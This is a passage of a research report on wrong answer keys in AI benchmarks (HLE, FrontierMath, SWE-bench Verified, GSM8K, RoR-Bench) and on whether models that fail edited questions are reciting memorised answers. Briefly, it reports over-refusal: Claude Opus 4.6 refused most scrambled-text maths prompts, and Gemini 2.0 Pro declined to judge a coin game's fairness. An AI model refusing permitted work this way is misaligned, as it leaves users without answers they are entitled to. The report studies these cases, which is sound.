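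Nananukul and Kejriwal designed their audit of medical questions to reduce this bias. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 three groups of questions in random order: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models in the comparison had missed, and 60 random questions that all twelve had solved. The auditor didn't know which group a question came from or what any model had answered. It saw the key but had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, then re-examined the 136 flagged questions and upheld 125 of the flags.

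Of the 60 flags that survived among the 445 disputed questions, 39 were for an ambiguous or flawed question, 15 for a second answer that was equally defensible, four for a wrong key, and two for an outdated key. Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and didn't change the models' order, except to separate two that had been tied.

Flags were much more common where many models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. On 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same wrong option, and flags survived on 59 of those 94. That leaves at most six flags for the 60 questions that every model solved. The small number is reassuring, but a sample of 60 is too small to detect rare errors, and an auditor that shares the other models' mistakes would accept the same wrong keys. Nananukul and Kejriwal have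 released the flagged questions and the reasons for each flag so that clinicians can review them.

*FrontierScience* discarded some tasks because OpenAI's own models had solved them, and warns that this biases the test against those models. Selecting questions for difficulty can also raise the share of wrong keys before any audit begins. Suppose that 4 of 100 draft questions have wrong keys and that a model solves 75 of the 96 sound ones. If the team keeps only the questions where the model's answer didn't match the key, 25 remain and 4 of them have wrong keys, so the error rate rises from 4% to 16%.

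Using models to approve new keys can produce the opposite error and hide a real drop in scores. *VeRA* (2026) generates variants of benchmark questions, and a program computes the keys for the mathematical ones. It also made 871 variants of the GPQA Diamond questions, whose answers no program could compute, so language models validated them. Sixteen models averaged 79.27% on the seed questions and 79.42% on the variants. These similar averages do not establish that the models gained nothing from having seen the originals, because a tested model is marked correct whenever it repeats a mistake that the validating models let through. *VeRA* reports these variants separately and does not use them to test whether models benefit from familiar questions, partly because no program computed their keys.

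## How many wrong answers survive expert checking?

Audits of benchmarks that experts wrote or reviewed have found faults in from about 6% to more than 40% of the questions. Most of these benchmarks contain new questions rather than edited ones, but their makers checked the answer keys in much the same ways as makers of edited benchmarks do. The rates depend heavily on which questions the auditors examined and what they counted as an error.

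### The review of Humanity's Last Exam

The most complete case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the set of 2,500 very hard questions that Zhai and colleagues later repaired. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected the questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Their *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes prizes of $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, and the organisers and reviewers approved the best questions in a second round.

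The reviewers did not have to solve the questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam*, an earlier version of the same paper, that reviewers could leave a solution unverified if checking it would take more than five minutes. The test against models made this riskier, because a question with a wrong key nearly always passes it.

After the release, the organisers ran a bug bounty inviting the public to report errors. Phan and colleagues also describe audits of 300 questions and give an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. The actual error rate may differ, since the expert who disagrees may be the one who is wrong.

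### What counts as an error

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, used human review and AI analysis to compare HLE's chemistry and biology answers with published research. It found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One disputed question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key lists oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and chemists expect it to be a solid, so a specialist could fairly object that it isn't a gas.

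HLE's organisers responded with their own review, in which several experts looked at each question on biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues put the disagreement rate at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. Much of the difference between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the counting rule. A single dissenter can be wrong because they don't know a result that another reviewer knows, but a majority can also outvote the one reviewer who has spotted a real error.

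Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, went through all 2,500 questions and judged the problem statement, the answer and the rationale (the author's worked solution) separately. Their experts, mostly with master's degrees or doctorates, sorted the questions into three groups:

| Outcome | Questions | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 668 | 26.7% | The problem and answer were sound as published |
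| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% | Experts corrected the problem, answer or rationale |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% | Experts could not establish whether the question was valid |

The 73% figure overstates how much of HLE was wrong, because the experts accepted a question only when they had positive evidence that it was sound. Many of the revised questions had a fault only in the rationale, which does not affect scores. Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct. The other fields, which they treated cautiously, make up about 22% of HLE and may account for much of the uncertain group.

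The published scores allow a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and gave separate results for questions whose problem or answer had changed. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
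| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the overall rise should equal the rise on the repaired questions multiplied by their share of the test. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the repaired questions, which implies a share of 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the full results, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the problem or the key that experts could identify and fix. Some of the uncertain questions are probably faulty too.

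The same arithmetic implies that Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 24% before the repairs on the questions that didn't change, compared with 43% on the repaired ones afterwards. For GPT-5.2 the figures are 40% and 52%. The repaired questions may never have been very hard, and may have passed the test against models only because their keys were wrong. The unchanged questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which may still have wrong keys. Seeing models' answers may also have biased the repairers. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points overall, slightly less than average.

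### Errors that a second solver would catch

Zhai and colleagues sorted the faults into 19 types, but most faults that affect scores in any benchmark have one of five causes. A second person who solves the question without seeing the key will catch faults with some of these causes much more often than others.

| Cause | Example | Would a second solver catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | A key names the wrong part of the brain as the site of an injury | Usually, unless both people make the same mistake |
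| Ambiguous question | The rarest noble gas | Only if the solver reads it differently from the author |
| Missing condition | The price of 10 pens at £2 for a pack of 3, when the question doesn't say whether the shop splits packs | Only if the solver makes a different assumption |
| Several valid answers | Two defensible options in a multiple-choice question | About half the time, if both are equally attractive |
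| Faulty grader | A program that rejects a correct answer | Only if someone runs the solver's answer through the program |

Wrong answers were the most common answer fault in HLE, ranging from about 70% of answer faults in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. In the brain example, a patient has lost function in the nerve that controls most of the eye's muscles. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, but most neurologists would know that the nerve starts in the midbrain.

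Another wrong key in HLE came from the question writer's knowledge of how hardware behaves in practice. The question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words for the main model to accept or reject. It asks what fraction of proposals the main model accepts if the two models are identical. In theory it accepts all of them, so the answer is 1. The question writer had answered "less than 1" because real chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. A second solver would probably have answered 1, but an adjudicator would still have had to decide whether the question was about the algorithm or the hardware.

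Missing conditions are harder to catch, because an expert can guess what the author meant, solve the problem and never report the fault. Another mathematician reviewed each problem in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, before release. A second review of 35 problems, which systems-analysis.ru summarises, found two wrong answers, six problems with missing conditions and two whose answers were too easy to guess. The LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that the first public example also had a meaningless formula in its statement. The problem's author agreed and corrected the formula, but replied that calling the whole problem nonsense went too far, since models had tried approaches that gave roughly the right answer.

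Models' stated confidence may help find questions with faulty problem statements. Zhai and colleagues found that models' average confidence on such questions in HLE rose by 2 to 11 points after the statements were repaired. That change is too small to identify a faulty question on its own, but it could help reviewers decide which questions to check first.

The main concern in SWE-bench Verified is faulty automatic tests, which serve as the answer key. Each of its 500 problems comes from an issue report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code but not the tests, and it solves the problem only if its change to the code passes all of them. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each problem.

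In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes a second audit, this time of 138 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%).** These demand details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.
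- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%).** These check for things the description never asked for. One original fix dealt with three separate issues in a mathematical function. The benchmark's description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

A reviewer can easily miss both main faults because the original fix passes the tests. They show up when a second engineer writes a new fix from the description alone and runs the tests on it. That check would still miss the opposite fault, a test so lax that it accepts a wrong fix, because a correct fix would pass too. Finding it requires submitting solutions known to be wrong, as Lai and colleagues did for DS-1000.

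### Random samples and suspicious ones

OpenAI's figure of 59.4% covers only the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tests are bound to be common in such a group. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests are less likely to reject correct solutions.

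A similar difference appears in the "platinum" benchmarks of Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), who rechecked parts of fifteen older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They wanted to measure how reliable models are on easy questions, which is impossible if most of the remaining "mistakes" are errors in the key. They ran several leading models on each question and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They later did the same for the whole test set of GSM8K, a school-maths benchmark.

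| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty | Share of those reviewed | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 219 | 120 | 55% | At least 9.1% of 1,319 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 82 | 59% | At least 16.4% of 500 |

The team removed 110 of the 120 faulty GSM8K questions, mostly because the wording was ambiguous, and corrected the answers to the other ten. A second solver would have caught the ten wrong answers more reliably than the ambiguous questions.

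A random sample avoids the problem. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had people recheck 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad set of four-option exam questions. The resulting set of 5,700 questions is called MMLU-Redux. They counted wrong keys as errors, as well as unclear questions or options and questions with no correct option or more than one. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, but in virology they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. Because error rates can vary this much by subject, an audit of only a few subjects may not represent the whole benchmark. FutureHouse's 29% has this limitation, since it covers only chemistry and biology.

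Epoch AI reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, rather than a sample, and corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed another 12, or 42% in total. The hardest tier had a slightly lower fault rate than the others, with faults in 19 of its 50 problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. An earlier check of 35 problems had found wrong answers or missing assumptions in at most eight, or 23%, but that sample was too small for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 10% to 40%.

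### How wrong keys limit and reorder scores

If a share *e* of the keys is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − *e*. On the original FrontierMath, such a model might have scored as little as 58%, unless it guessed the intended answers to faulty problems. After the corrections, all scores rose, and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, reached 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the fourth.

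This ceiling narrows the gaps between strong models' scores but does not by itself change their order. The order can change if some models match the wrong keys more often than others. If a share *e* of the questions are faulty, a model that answers a share *a* of the sound questions correctly and matches the key on a share *m* of the faulty ones scores (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*. When *e* = 0.1, a model that solves 95% of the sound questions and never matches a wrong key scores 85.5%. A weaker model that solves 90% of the sound questions and matches half of the wrong keys scores 86%.

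The errors in HLE and FrontierMath had little effect on model rankings. Epoch AI says models rank similarly on the old and new versions of FrontierMath. On the full HLE set, the seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results kept their order, apart from two that had been tied. On the repaired questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

On the original GSM8K test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, each made 45 errors. On the corrected version, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. The corrections removed 43 of Claude's errors but only 28 of Llama's, so Llama's answers had matched the faulty keys more often. Those answers may have been in its training data, or it may have interpreted the ambiguous questions as their writers did.

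There is direct evidence that training data helped models pass faulty tests on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, a Django problem, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, correctly, that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or other details of particular problems. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels "Flawed". The faulty keys here reward contamination, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass tests that reject an equally good fix from a model that has never seen it.

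## Does a lower score on the edited questions show memorisation?

A model can lose marks on edited questions without reciting anything, although Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, take such a loss as proof that models were reciting solutions. Their evidence comes from RoR-Bench, a Chinese benchmark of mostly primary-school puzzles, where the strongest models of early 2025 lost well over half of their marks when annotators changed a few words in each question.

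To build the benchmark, 17 annotators collected puzzles from the web and edited them. Each edit had to change as few words as possible, and the new puzzle had to have only one reasonable answer and require a completely different solution. One of six moderators then checked each pair of original and edited puzzles, and several reviewed the borderline pairs. The benchmark has 215 pairs, 158 in text and 57 about images such as optical illusions.

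In one pair, a boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water travels downstream for 8 hours on a 3 km/h current, and the solver must find the return time. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and returns at 12 km/h, so the answer is 12 hours. In the variant, the boat *drifts* downstream, so it covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km and needs 2 hours to return. OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours both times.

DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, scored 86.5% on the original text puzzles and 22.7% on the variants. It attempted each puzzle five times. If a puzzle counts as solved when at least one attempt is correct, the scores are 92.4% and 34.8%, so random mistakes explain little of the drop.

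In the recite-or-solve arithmetic, a 64-point gap means that R1 recited its answer 64% of the time, if nothing else lowered its score on the variants. But the variants may be harder, or their keys may be wrong. R1 may also have treated the edits as typos, or reasoned too little before answering.

### Harder variants

Researchers can test whether a variant is harder by giving both versions to people, as Gardner and colleagues did for some of their contrast sets. Yan and colleagues accept that people often fall for trick questions, but they responded by giving the models worked examples rather than testing people.

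*The Riddle Riddle* did test people. It took 30 riddles from the web and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine models each answered every item ten times, and 100 adults each answered three original and three altered riddles.

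| | Riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered riddles much easier, so ordinary difficulty can't explain why the models did worse on them. But the comparison isn't quite even, because people had unlimited time, while the models had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, without reasoning at length first.

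A model may also have good reason to expect a trick, since almost every text on the web that reads like a riddle has one. *The Riddle Riddle* responds that even if this expectation is statistically rational, the models still failed to check whether the question they were given needed a trick.

The evidence on difficulty is weaker for MATH-Perturb. Its hard variants are harder by design, and no comparison group of people attempted the benchmark.

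### Disputable keys

If R1 could solve the RoR-Bench variants as well as the originals, about 74% of the variants' keys would have to be wrong to bring its score down to 22.7%. That is far more than any audit of an expert-checked benchmark has found. Wrong keys can still account for part of the drop, and one of Yan and colleagues' examples has a doubtful key.

In the original puzzle, four people have to swim across a river with one swimming ring. At most two can use it at a time, and someone has to carry it back for the others. The swimmers take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes alone, and a pair takes as long as its slower member. The task is to find a way for all four to cross within 17 minutes.

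| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The 1-minute and 2-minute swimmers cross | 2 |
| The 1-minute swimmer brings the ring back | 1 |
| The 5-minute and 10-minute swimmers cross | 10 |
| The 2-minute swimmer brings the ring back | 2 |
| The 1-minute and 2-minute swimmers cross again | 2 |
| Total | 17 |

The variant adds that only people who can't swim need the ring, and that the three fastest can swim. According to the key, the two slowest share the ring while the other two swim beside them, so everyone crosses in 10 minutes. When Yan and colleagues gave o1 an English translation, its answer still had someone bring the ring back, and they describe the model as tricked.

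But the question in the variant is still how everyone can cross within 17 minutes. The old plan breaks none of the new rules and takes exactly 17 minutes, so it is a correct answer to the question as worded, even though the edit made a faster plan possible. The changed-answer rule exists to prevent edits that leave the old answer correct.

The marking would not have exposed this fault, since GPT-4o compared each answer with the key under strict instructions not to question the key. Yan and colleagues added those instructions because GPT-4o otherwise tended to blame the problem instead of the answer. They read this as another sign of recitation, and sometimes it probably was, but an objection would have been reasonable in the case of the swimming ring.

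Checking by a moderator is still better protection than the procedure used for *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark of altered puzzles. The researchers wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles by hand and validated them largely by reading models' responses. If a model gave an unintended but valid answer, they reworded the puzzle. For 43 of the more open-ended variants, two annotators repeatedly proposed a narrower question, ran the models they planned to test and looked for remaining ambiguity.

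This procedure finds the ambiguities that models happen to expose. It is much less likely to find a wrong key, because an annotator who expects models to fail can easily mistake a correct answer for a failure. Having someone solve the questions again without seeing the key would have tested it directly. The procedure also fits the wording to the models being tested, which Gardner and colleagues warned against.

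Three people independently marked the models' answers to all 149 variants, but they were asked to decide only whether each answer meant the same as the key. One variant describes a dog that crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without wetting its fur, and the key is that the dog is bald. The marking guide says that a frozen river may be another plausible explanation, but that markers should ignore this.

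*The Riddle Riddle* handled the same difficulty better, because its main results count valid answers missing from the key as correct, including some answers to the original riddles. For example, a cowboy who leaves on Monday in the altered riddle could still have a horse called Sunday. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles whether or not these answers counted, so disputable keys do not explain the lower scores.

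### Edits that look like typing errors

A model that treats a small edit as a typing error will give the original answer, which the original-answer rate counts as recitation.

In one of the original puzzles in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' benchmark, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. The ants avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the answer key gives the probability as 0.

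Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One of them wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so it had detected the edit and treated it as a mistake. That correction is reasonable, because an ant that must go clockwise isn't picking at random.

Yan and colleagues tested this explanation on RoR-Bench by adding to each prompt a guarantee that the problems were correct and an instruction to follow their literal meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models.

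| Model | Originals | Variants | Originals, with instruction | Variants, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |

The instruction raised o1's score on the variants by 11 points but R1's by less than 4. Silent correction of supposed errors may therefore explain a noticeable part of the drop in o1's score. It probably explains little of the drop in R1's, unless R1 did not follow the instruction.

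But the instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles by 37 points, because the model became too literal. For example, when asked whether a coin game was fair, it replied that it couldn't answer because the question didn't define fairness.

Showing models what kind of question to expect helped some of them more. When given five other altered puzzles with their solutions, o1 scored 43.9% on the variants. It scored 49.4% when given the original puzzle, its solution and the instruction about literal meaning. R1 scored below 30% in both cases.

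The doubt about typing errors is greatest for the 32 text variants that have no solution. One asks how to find the ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance, and another which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows. Without help, no model scored above 15% on these variants:

| Model | No help | Literal-meaning instruction | Instruction and one unsolvable example |
|---|---|---|---|
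| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 11.3 |
| o1 | 13.8 | 26.9 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 13.1 | 30.6 | 58.1 |

Exam questions nearly always have a solution, so a solver who reaches a contradiction has reason to suspect a misprint. Yan and colleagues instead compare the models to people with an implanted belief that every problem has a solution. The instruction's guarantee that a problem is correct may strengthen that belief, since it sounds like a guarantee that the problem can be solved. GPT-4.5's score rose above 50% once an example showed that "no solution" was an acceptable answer, so much of its failure came from the test not making this clear. R1's score rose much less.

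The overall result does not depend on these 32 variants. R1's published scores imply that it got about 28% of the other 126 text variants right, compared with 22.7% of the full set. For o1, the figures are 34% and 30%.

### Sensitivity to wording

Unfamiliar wording can also lower a score. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that three open-weight models changed their answers to between 28.8% and 45.1% of school-maths problems after trivial edits, such as a new name for a character or "5 dollars" in place of "$5". For models this unstable, readers can infer little about memorisation from a drop on variants with new answers unless the researchers also report the drop on paraphrases.

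The leading models of 2026 are much steadier. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the words, wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid, or mixed it letter by letter with a second problem. The prompt explained how to decode the text for every disguise except one, which only inserted double negatives. The mathematics and the answer stayed the same.

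On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two of the open-weight models lost 47% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer most of the prompts that rearranged letters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters classified the scrambled text as an attack. Claude's drop is similar to those of the weakest models, but the refusals aren't evidence of poor reasoning or memorisation.

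Unlike edits that change the answer, these disguises leave the old answer correct, as a paraphrase does, so a steady score doesn't rule out recitation. A falling score doesn't show recitation either, because the model may have failed to decode the text. Most of the disguises also depart much further from normal writing than any minimal edit.

The results make it less likely that unfamiliar wording, rather than memorisation, explains the leading models' lower scores. GPT-5.4 coped with scrambled competition problems, but its score fell from 86.0% to 43.3% on the plainly worded items of *The Riddle Riddle*. However, it used its highest reasoning effort on the scrambled problems and no extended reasoning on the riddles.

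### Remembering the question or expecting its type

*The Riddle Riddle* also has more direct evidence of memorisation. The better a model remembered a riddle, the better it did on that riddle and the worse it did on the variant. A harder variant or a wrong key would not by itself produce these opposite effects, and the analysis accounts for differences in model strength and riddle difficulty.

Comparing individual models shows that memory doesn't account for everything. The first column of figures gives the share of the 30 riddles that each model completed almost word for word.

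| Model | Riddles recalled | Accuracy on riddles | Accuracy on altered riddles | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% | 22.8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same number of riddles, but Claude's score fell six times as far. A model can evidently recall a riddle and still detect that the question has changed. Qwen3.5's score fell 23 points even though it reproduced only one riddle almost word for word, but it closely paraphrased many of the others.

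A general tendency to answer riddles as if they contained a trick would lower scores on the altered versions, even without any memory of the particular riddle. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if there were a trick when a literal reading was enough. Claude did this on about 78% of the altered riddles and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 3%.

*MedEinst* (2026) tests for a similar problem in medicine, the Einstellung effect, in which someone sticks to a familiar solution that no longer fits. It uses pairs of cases in which subtle counter-evidence changes the diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck with the familiar diagnosis 60.9% of the time, more often than less capable models. The study attributes this to larger models learning the usual patterns so well that they become overconfident in their first impression. A doctor who has seen many typical cases can make the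 same mistake with a patient they have never met. Removing the test questions from a model's training data would therefore not prevent this error.

Giving the original answer to an altered version of a famous problem suggests recall more strongly. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and a sheep or goat is behind each of the others. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another that hides an animal, and the contestant does better to switch. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) changed the problem so that the contestant wants a particular "golden" sheep. The host, who can't tell the two sheep apart, opens one of the other doors with a sheep behind it, choosing at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

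| Behind the contestant's door | Chance at the start | Chance that the host then reveals the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The products add up to 1/2, so the chance that the golden sheep is behind the contestant's own door is (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, and the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", which is right for the original problem. The only other wrong option was that it makes no difference, so a model that was guessing and got it wrong would also have said "switch" about half the time.

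### Did the models keep their old methods?

Huang and colleagues attribute many of the errors on MATH-Perturb's hard variants to models applying learned methods without checking whether they still apply. If that is the main cause, a model's solution to a hard variant should look much like its solution to the seed question.

In *SHAPE of Thinking*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 115 problems from the test split. They collected written solutions from six open models and had a language model label each step with one or more of eleven strategies, such as splitting a problem into cases, working backwards or checking a result. They then calculated each strategy's share of the labels in every solution.

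To compare two solutions, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the shares of one kind of strategy in the two solutions and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, the divergence is

½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

where Σ means adding up over all eleven kinds. It is 0 if the two solutions use the same mixture of strategies and 1 if they have none in common.

| Model | Seed | Simple | Hard | Divergence, seed to simple | Divergence, seed to hard |
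|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 84.0% | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 92.0% | 95.0% | 71.0% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 97.0% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 0.041 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.7% | 58.3% | 31.3% | 0.152 | 0.253 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 69.6% | 40.9% | 0.197 | 0.231 |

All six models changed their mix of strategies more on the hard variants than on the simple ones, and this difference appeared within the first five steps. So they generally did not approach a hard variant the same way as the original question. Strategies would also vary somewhat between two attempts at the same question, but the comparison with the simple variants accounts for that.

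The changes are modest. If a solution used only two kinds of strategy, a divergence of about 0.042 would mean that one kind's share fell from 62% to 38%, and a divergence of 0.066 would mean that it fell from 65% to 35%.

Song and colleagues conclude that lower accuracy alone doesn't show that a model kept its old strategies, but accept that it may still have reused particular ones. The averages combine the hard variants a model solved with those it failed. Qwen3-8B could have changed its approach on the 84% it got right and used the old method on the rest. The categories are also too broad to catch some mistakes. In the floor-function problem, for example, the solutions to the seed question and the hard variant would both be labelled as splitting into cases.

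The labels are imperfect, since the labelling model scored 77% on a measure of agreement with human experts. Also, the steps a model writes down may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### Results with more reasoning

From early results on RoR-Bench, Yan and colleagues concluded that extended reasoning improved scores on the original puzzles but did not seem to help on the altered versions. On the altered versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8% without extended reasoning and 25.1% with it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21.4% without it and 23.8% with it.

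Later in 2025, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found the opposite on their 149 variants:

| Developer | Model with reasoning | Model without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3: 59.7% | GPT-4o: 29.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 58.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 48.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 46.3% |

OpenAI's o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 got wrong. The models in each row differ in age and training as well as in reasoning, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

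Avena and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in June 2026 by testing eight models with reasoning on and off. They used 50 textbook exercises in probability and 20 counterintuitive problems, most of them open-ended. Average accuracy across all models and settings was 96% on the textbook exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems. Reasoning made a modest difference to scores on the textbook exercises and a large difference on the counterintuitive problems, except for Mistral Large 3. GPT-5.4 with reasoning had the best score on the counterintuitive problems, 84%.

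Avena and colleagues also compared famous paradoxes with disguised versions that kept the same mathematical structure. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average, and the models with reasoning off did worst. Some of the stronger models recognised the source anyway, so the drop may understate how much the models relied on familiar wording. But there were so few problems that a few awkward ones could account for much of the difference.

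A model with a reasoning mode may not use it well. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested smaller models trained on the written reasoning of larger ones. On arithmetic problems with counterfactual rules, these models mostly worked straight through to an answer without going back to check. Starting their reply with a word such as "Okay", which prompts them to reconsider as they go, raised performance by up to 60%. Part of a drop on edited questions may therefore come from how a model starts its answer, and a different prompt could remove that part.

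At the highest settings, leading models handle at least some altered classics fairly well. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes several kinds of thinking, includes a new version of the river puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. A 60 kg traveller has a raft that carries up to 70 kg. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, the cabbage weighs 1 kg, and a 1 kg dove provides 5 kg of lift when held.

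The traditional solution takes seven crossings, because the traveller can carry only one thing at a time. Here, the traveller can finish in three by taking the goat over, returning alone, and then bringing the wolf, the cabbage and the dove together, since 60 + 10 + 1 + 1 − 5 = 67 kg. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark averaged 0.796 out of 1 on this problem, with partial credit.

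The finding that reasoning doesn't help has therefore not held up, but the drop in scores on edited questions has persisted. In Song and colleagues' rerun of MATH-Perturb, the four models that write long solutions still scored 10 to 24 points lower on the hard variants than on the simple ones, although much of that gap may be because the hard variants require harder mathematics.

It is less clear how far the riddle results apply to leading models that reason at length. *The Riddle Riddle* has the best evidence that memory matters, but none of its nine models used extended reasoning. The evidence from models that did use it comes largely from 20 probability problems and one river puzzle, and developers have since released stronger models. Rerunning the 30 pairs of riddles with extended reasoning switched on would show how much of the 34-point gap comes from answering without it.

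## What does it cost, how many questions are needed, and who can write them?

The time needed per question depends mostly on how hard it is to be sure of the right answer. It can take a researcher 30 seconds to change the answer to a question about two photos, but experts have spent about two hours per question on university science problems that lecturers had already written and solved.

### Time per question

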